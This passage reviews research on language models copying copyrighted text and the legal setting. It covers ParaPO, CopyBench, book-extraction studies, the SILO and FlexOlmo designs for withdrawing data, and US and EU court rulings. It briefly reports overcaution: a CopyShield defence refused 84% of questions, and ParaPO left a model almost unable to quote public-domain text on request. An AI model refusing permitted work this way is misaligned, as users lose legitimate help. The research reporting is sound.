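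On the base model Llama3.1-8B, this cut copying from books from 15.6% to 1.6%, although the training passages all came from the web. The model had apparently learned a general tendency to avoid memorized text. Two "unlearning" methods, which train a model to forget chosen documents, did slightly better on the books they targeted but barely changed copying in creative writing. With ParaPO, the share of eleven-word sequences in creative writing that also occurred in a large training collection fell from 17.3% to 12.9%. The book figures are not comparable with CopyBench's, because the books are different and any ROUGE-L score above 0.5 counts as copying.

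After ParaPO, however, the model almost stopped quoting, even on request. When asked for the opening of a public-domain book or for a well-known poem, the original model succeeded 26.5% of the time, while the ParaPO version succeeded 1.5% of the time. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems also fell, from 58.0% to 53.5%.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues then made the behaviour adjustable by adding a system prompt to each training pair that said whether copying was allowed, and reversing the preference when copying was allowed. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities. On Tulu 3 8B, plain ParaPO had lowered quotation recall from 28.0% to 5.5%, while the adjustable version kept recall at 27.5% when copying was allowed. When copying was forbidden, the adjustable version cut web-page copying from 19.9% to 7.6%, though the model also became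 worse at following instructions. Since the model can still recall quotations when copying is allowed, the memorized text must still be in its parameters.

The ParaPO paper acknowledges that its method does not directly target non-literal copying. On CopyBench, with ParaPO, the share of Tulu 3 8B's stories that had at least five of a novel's events fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, but the share that had at least three of its characters rose from 5.9% to 6.4%.

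### Measurements on newer models

CopyBench reports an average over its 16 books, which can hide large differences between them. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization separately for each of 200 books on 14 models with public parameters. They counted a 50-token passage as memorized if the model, given the 50 tokens before it, had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it exactly.

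Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. By this measure, it had memorized about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, essentially all of George Orwell's *1984* and 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*. But it had memorized less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. The average for random passages from the Books3 collection was about 0.6%. Cooper and colleagues also used this model to generate a nearly exact copy of the whole Harry Potter book. CopyBench's 10.5% for the closely related Llama3-70B may likewise reflect heavy copying from a few famous books.

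This study also tested books published after the training of Llama 3.1 ended, a comparison that CopyBench lacks. In those books, only copyright notices and popular quotations counted as memorized, so chance is very unlikely to explain the high figures for other books.

Commercial models can reproduce whole books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced four complete books nearly verbatim, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced passages from *The Hobbit* and xAI's Grok 3 produced passages from *The Catcher in the Rye*.

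There is less evidence on plots and style. *ISACL* (2025) used CopyBench's data to test whether the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B could reveal copying, and found non-literal copying harder to detect than literal copying. In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) adopt CopyBench's distinction between literal and non-literal copying but criticise the benchmark for lacking statistically calibrated thresholds. They set their own threshold by comparing passages from unrelated books, and count a score as non-literal copying only if they would expect fewer than about one in 1,000 such comparisons to reach it.

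CopyShield trained Llama 3.1 8B to memorize five public-domain novels and tested three defences. The defence that left the least non-literal copying monitors the model's internal activity and refuses to answer if it detects recall of a protected book. Only 1 answer in 200 exceeded the threshold for non-literal copying, but the defence had refused 84% of the questions. DPO training nearly eliminated literal copying but produced repetitive or otherwise broken text in 58% of answers to factual questions. Unlike CopyBench's, CopyShield's non-literal questions ask the model to describe a scene from the book, so a legitimate summary can count as copying.

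In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) measure more than shared events and names. They had a language model judge similarities in writing style, narrative voice, plot, characters and setting, using criteria drawn from European Union copyright law. Llama 3.2 models showed some stylistic similarity to a set of translated historical Dutch works even before the researchers trained them on those works, which suggests that part of any such score does not come from copying. Training on the works raised the similarity on all these features. Unlearning then lowered it substantially, but traces of the style remained. Legal experts have not yet checked whether the judging model's scores match what a court would consider infringement.

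## What the two designs mean for copyright law and for consent

### Removing a book from SILO

Retraining is the only sure way to remove a book from a model's parameters, but a developer can delete a book from SILO's datastore. Min and colleagues tested the effect of removing books with J.K. Rowling's seven Harry Potter novels. They tested the model on each novel in turn, using one of two datastores that each contained about a billion tokens from Books3. One datastore included the remaining six novels, and the second included no Harry Potter novels.

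With no datastore, SILO's perplexity on the novels averaged 17.4. It fell to 12.9 when the datastore included the other six books and was 16.5 when it excluded them, so removing them undid 80% of the improvement. Pythia scored 10.1, but its training data includes Books3, so it may have trained on the books in the test.

Neither datastore ever held the tested novel. The experiment therefore shows how much the other Harry Potter books help SILO predict that novel, and that removing them eliminates most of that help. It does not show how readily SILO would reproduce a stored book verbatim, which is probably what Rowling's publisher would ask first. SILO's design guarantees that a deleted entry has no further influence, but a second copy of the novel, or another stored book that quotes it at length, still contributes until someone finds and deletes it.

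### Attribution and payment

The search also shows where a prediction came from. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to continue a sentence about a mass breakout in the sixth novel. The closest stored passage came from the fourth novel, where Sirius Black recalls who sent him to prison, and the next word in both is "Azkaban". A developer could show users the stored passage, or a copyright notice for it.

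Min and colleagues suggest that owners could receive credit or money each time their text contributes to a prediction. They give no formula, but the kNN-LM weights could be used to calculate each owner's share. In the earlier worked example, "Azkaban" had a final probability of 0.19, of which the stored text contributed 0.182 and the parameters 0.008. The nearer of the two matching passages had 73% of the matching weight, so its owner would get about 70% of the credit for that word.

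Credit would be much harder to divide in real searches. SILO retrieves up to 32,768 neighbours for each token, so thousands of owners might share the credit for one word, often a common one such as "the". The programmers whose code trained the parameters would get nothing, because nobody can trace their contribution in the same way.

An owner might also license text for the datastore but not for training, since text in the datastore is easy to withdraw later. Owners do not have that choice with an ordinary model.

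### SILO's legal argument and its limits

Min and colleagues argue that keeping copyrighted text in a datastore, with attribution and opt-outs, makes a fair use defence more likely to succeed. They also say the design suits the GDPR, because a developer can look up, correct or erase an entry about a person.

The SILO paper concedes that a developer may still need permission to store a copyrighted work when giving credit is not enough, and that SILO does not stop the model from copying stored text. kNN-LM could encourage such copying. If the model has begun to repeat a stored page, the closest match is likely to be that same page, which makes the page's next word more likely. A developer can add a filter against verbatim copying, but CopyBench's results with MemFree suggest that this would not stop the model from retelling the plot.

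The GDPR argument has a gap too. The team did not filter personal information out of OLC, whose legal text includes millions of court opinions that often name people. A named person who wanted to be erased from the model would face the usual problem of removing text from its parameters.

An opt-out is also much weaker than consent. The developer uses the text first, and the owner then has to find out and object, separately for each developer. A bestselling novelist has a publisher and lawyers to help with this, but the people who wrote the Enron emails in one of SILO's datastores probably never learned of the experiment. SILO's design would also allow a developer to ask first, storing only text whose owners had agreed and deleting it if they changed their minds. The datastore would then be smaller, and SILO's perplexity depends heavily on how much text it can search.

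### FlexOlmo: training without handing over the text

Min and colleagues also mentioned that future work could train separate sets of parameters on low-risk and high-risk text. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), which Hajishirzi and Min coauthored, develops a version of this in which data owners do the training themselves.

FlexOlmo starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Each data owner takes a copy and adds an "expert", a second version of the layers that process each token separately. The owner trains the expert on private text for 50 billion tokens, keeping the public model's parameters fixed, and hands over the expert but not the text. Because all the experts are trained alongside the same fixed model, they can be combined even though their owners never shared data.

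A component called a router decides which experts to use for each token. If a vector x represents the token, expert i gets the score rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is a vector that the owner trains along with the expert. The model uses the four experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ sᵢ Mᵢ(x),

where Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and sᵢ is a weight that rises with its score. To withdraw a collection, the developer deletes Mᵢ and rᵢ. The other experts need no retraining.

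The team trained experts on seven collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The paper reports an average gain of 41% over the public model, but its results for the full model don't support that figure. The average score rises from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of 24%. About half of that gain comes from mathematics (8.2 to 48.5) and code (1.1 to 17.2), where the public model was very weak.

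Keeping the data apart can lower performance. In a smaller experiment with four collections, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the same text together scored 51.5 but used about twice as much computation. When the two used equal computation, FlexOlmo scored slightly higher.

Dropping the news expert lowered the model's score for writing news and barely changed its other scores. But dropping an expert withdraws the owner's whole collection. If a freelance journalist objects to the use of one article, the newspaper must retrain its expert or withdraw it, whereas a SILO developer could delete just that article.

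An expert's parameters can also reveal some of the text it was trained on. Shi and colleagues gave each model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and had it generate 256 more, ten times per document. They counted a document as recovered if any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 1.6% for a model trained separately on the mathematics collection and 0.7% for FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert. The public model, which was trained on none of the collection, scored 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one natural continuation.

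The team considers these rates a likely upper bound, because mathematics was the smallest collection and its expert trained on the text three times. The bound may not hold for famous novels, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much more of some books than of others. For private text, Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one document can affect the parameters.

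FlexOlmo's data owners were also largely simulated. The team assembled the collections itself, partly from web pages, and took the Reddit posts from a dataset that predates the site's 2023 restrictions on using them this way. The experiments show that owners could contribute on these terms, but they did not test whether any would agree to do so.

FlexOlmo's public model raises a more basic problem of consent. Its training text came from Common Crawl, with news and creative writing removed, and the FlexOlmo paper treats this text as free to use without restriction. Under SILO's licence classes, web pages with no clear licence are high-risk and stay out of the parameters. Nobody can withdraw such a page from FlexOlmo by dropping an expert, because every expert depends on the public model. Its training text does not meet the standard that Hajishirzi and her coauthors set for SILO. A developer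 could meet that standard by training the public model on the Common Pile.

### US rulings on training

When SILO appeared in 2023, no US court had decided whether training a language model on copyrighted books was fair use. Two federal judges in California ruled on it in the same week of June 2025, and both found for the developer, though for different reasons.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use. He reasoned that the training taught the model and did not substitute for the books, according to Mondaq's *District Court Refuses to Certify Fair Use Decision for Early Appellate Review*. But he ruled that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of pirated books and keep them in a permanent library. Willkie's *Fair Use or Foul Play* (2026) reports that he stressed the company would keep the copies "forever", even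 if it never trained on them. Anthropic agreed that August to settle the case for $1.5 billion, according to the Law Reporters' *NY Judge Rejects OpenAI Bid*.

The decision complicates SILO's premise that a copyrighted book is riskier in the parameters than in the datastore, because Alsup accepted the training but objected to the stored copies. His objection concerned piracy, so it does not settle whether a developer may keep lawfully bought books for retrieval. However, a developer who fills a datastore with pirated books gains no protection by leaving them out of the training data.

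Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled that training was fair use. He found that the creative nature of the books favoured the authors, but that the other factors favoured Meta, even though it had copied whole books. He added that the authors might well have won with evidence of "market dilution", as Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) reports. A model could cause this by flooding the market with competing books that don't copy any particular original. Alsup had rejected this kind of harm, according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*. If other courts accept this theory of harm, SILO's separation will help little, because a flood of new thrillers hurts thriller writers whether the model trained on their books or looks them up.

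The authors cannot appeal yet. Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Chhabria decided to wait until the issue could be appealed together with other cases. Claims that Meta uploaded and distributed pirated books are still pending, and AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* lists a hearing for 25 February 2027.

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a legal search engine to rival Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS using Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), decided on 29 September, Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use, because ROSS meant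 to compete directly and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

ROSS's arrangement was the reverse of SILO's, because it trained on protected text and retrieved passages from about ten million court opinions that nobody owns. Users never saw the headnotes, and ROSS argued in the trial court that its system had only turned them into numerical data. The trial judge rejected that defence, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* recounts. The case therefore supports SILO's caution about which text a model is trained on. It is less clear how widely the ruling applies, because ROSS's system did not generate text and few novelists compete with a chatbot as directly as Westlaw did with ROSS. The decision also does not bind courts in California or New York.

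### A European opinion on retrieval

The first generative AI case to reach the European Union's highest court is mainly about retrieval. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google because Google's Gemini chatbot finds news articles online and uses them to answer questions. The case concerns a special right EU law gives press publishers over online use of their work. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, concluded that such answers can infringe the right in some circumstances, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

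In *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Rijo (2026) reports on a legal opinion that Gemini can infringe these rights when its answers let readers skip the article or when its retrieval gets past a paywall. Facts remain free to use. The opinion is not binding, and the judges have yet to rule.

In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (2026), Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of them. The second point is a problem for SILO's design, particularly for news, where the datastore brought one of its largest improvements. A developer who moved news articles from the training text to a datastore could move them from a use that the press right does not cover to one that it may cover. Ordinary copyright could still apply to the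 training, which Szpunar says involves acts of reproduction.

The opinion also bears on whether an opt-out gives owners a real choice. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with a company like Google, though no competition authority has found that they can. The same doubt applies to SILO, because a publisher that depends on the developer for readers may not dare to ask for an article's removal from the datastore, even though deleting it is technically easy.

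### Retold plots in court and in CopyBench

The Authors Guild's case against OpenAI comes closest to what CopyBench is meant to measure because, unlike *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, it involves output that allegedly infringed. The Guild sued in September 2023, and the case is now part of a group of lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss the claim about ChatGPT's output, relying on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025).

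One was a summary of *A Game of Thrones*. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Class Action Lawsuit Against OpenAI Moves Forward* quotes Stein's view that it conveyed the book's "overall tone and feel" by repeating its plot, characters and themes. He thought outlines for sequels could also be substantially similar to the originals. He decided only that a jury could reasonably find the texts similar enough, not that OpenAI had infringed. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) mentions an earlier decision in which Stein found that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles. The different rulings make sense if a novel's plot is mostly invention and a news report is mostly fact.

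Both sides have since asked Stein to rule without a trial. According to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), the written arguments were complete by late November 2026, but the court had not set a hearing. Hendrix (2026) counts 56 briefs from outsiders that Stein accepted, in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Some of the outsiders disagree about whether developers could realistically ask for consent. The law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that licensing text on the scale of the internet is impossible, while the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that a robust market for training licences already exists. If that market exists, a system that uses text first and waits for objections is harder to defend.

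SILO's separation would not prevent the model from retelling Martin's plot. If his novels were in the datastore, the model could use them to write a summary like ChatGPT's. The developer could at least see which passages the search had returned, and delete the books.

CopyBench's counts of events and characters resemble Stein's reasoning, but they are a much cruder test. Under *Nichols*, a court has to decide how close each borrowed element is to an idea, while CopyBench gives every event the same weight. The event descriptions average fewer than ten words, so some matches may be closer to an idea, such as a lawyer losing a trial, than to anything copyright protects.

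The benchmark also doesn't measure the order of events, which Chafee counted as part of a story's protected pattern. A story that copied five events in a different order would score the same as one that kept the book's order. Matching names is a poor way to detect copied characters, because a model could reproduce a boy wizard in every detail and score zero by renaming him.

Sag argues that courts should judge a model by its output under realistic conditions. CopyBench's test for literal copying supplies 200 words of the novel in the prompt, which few ordinary users would do. Its request for an original story is much closer to normal use, although the opening comes from the novel's plot. CopyBench also does not measure the effect on the book's market or the other fair use factors.

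Chen and colleagues warn readers not to draw legal conclusions from their experiments, and say their methods cannot establish whether a particular text infringes. A story that scores below the threshold may still infringe, so the scores are better suited to comparing models or choosing stories for a lawyer to compare with the novel.
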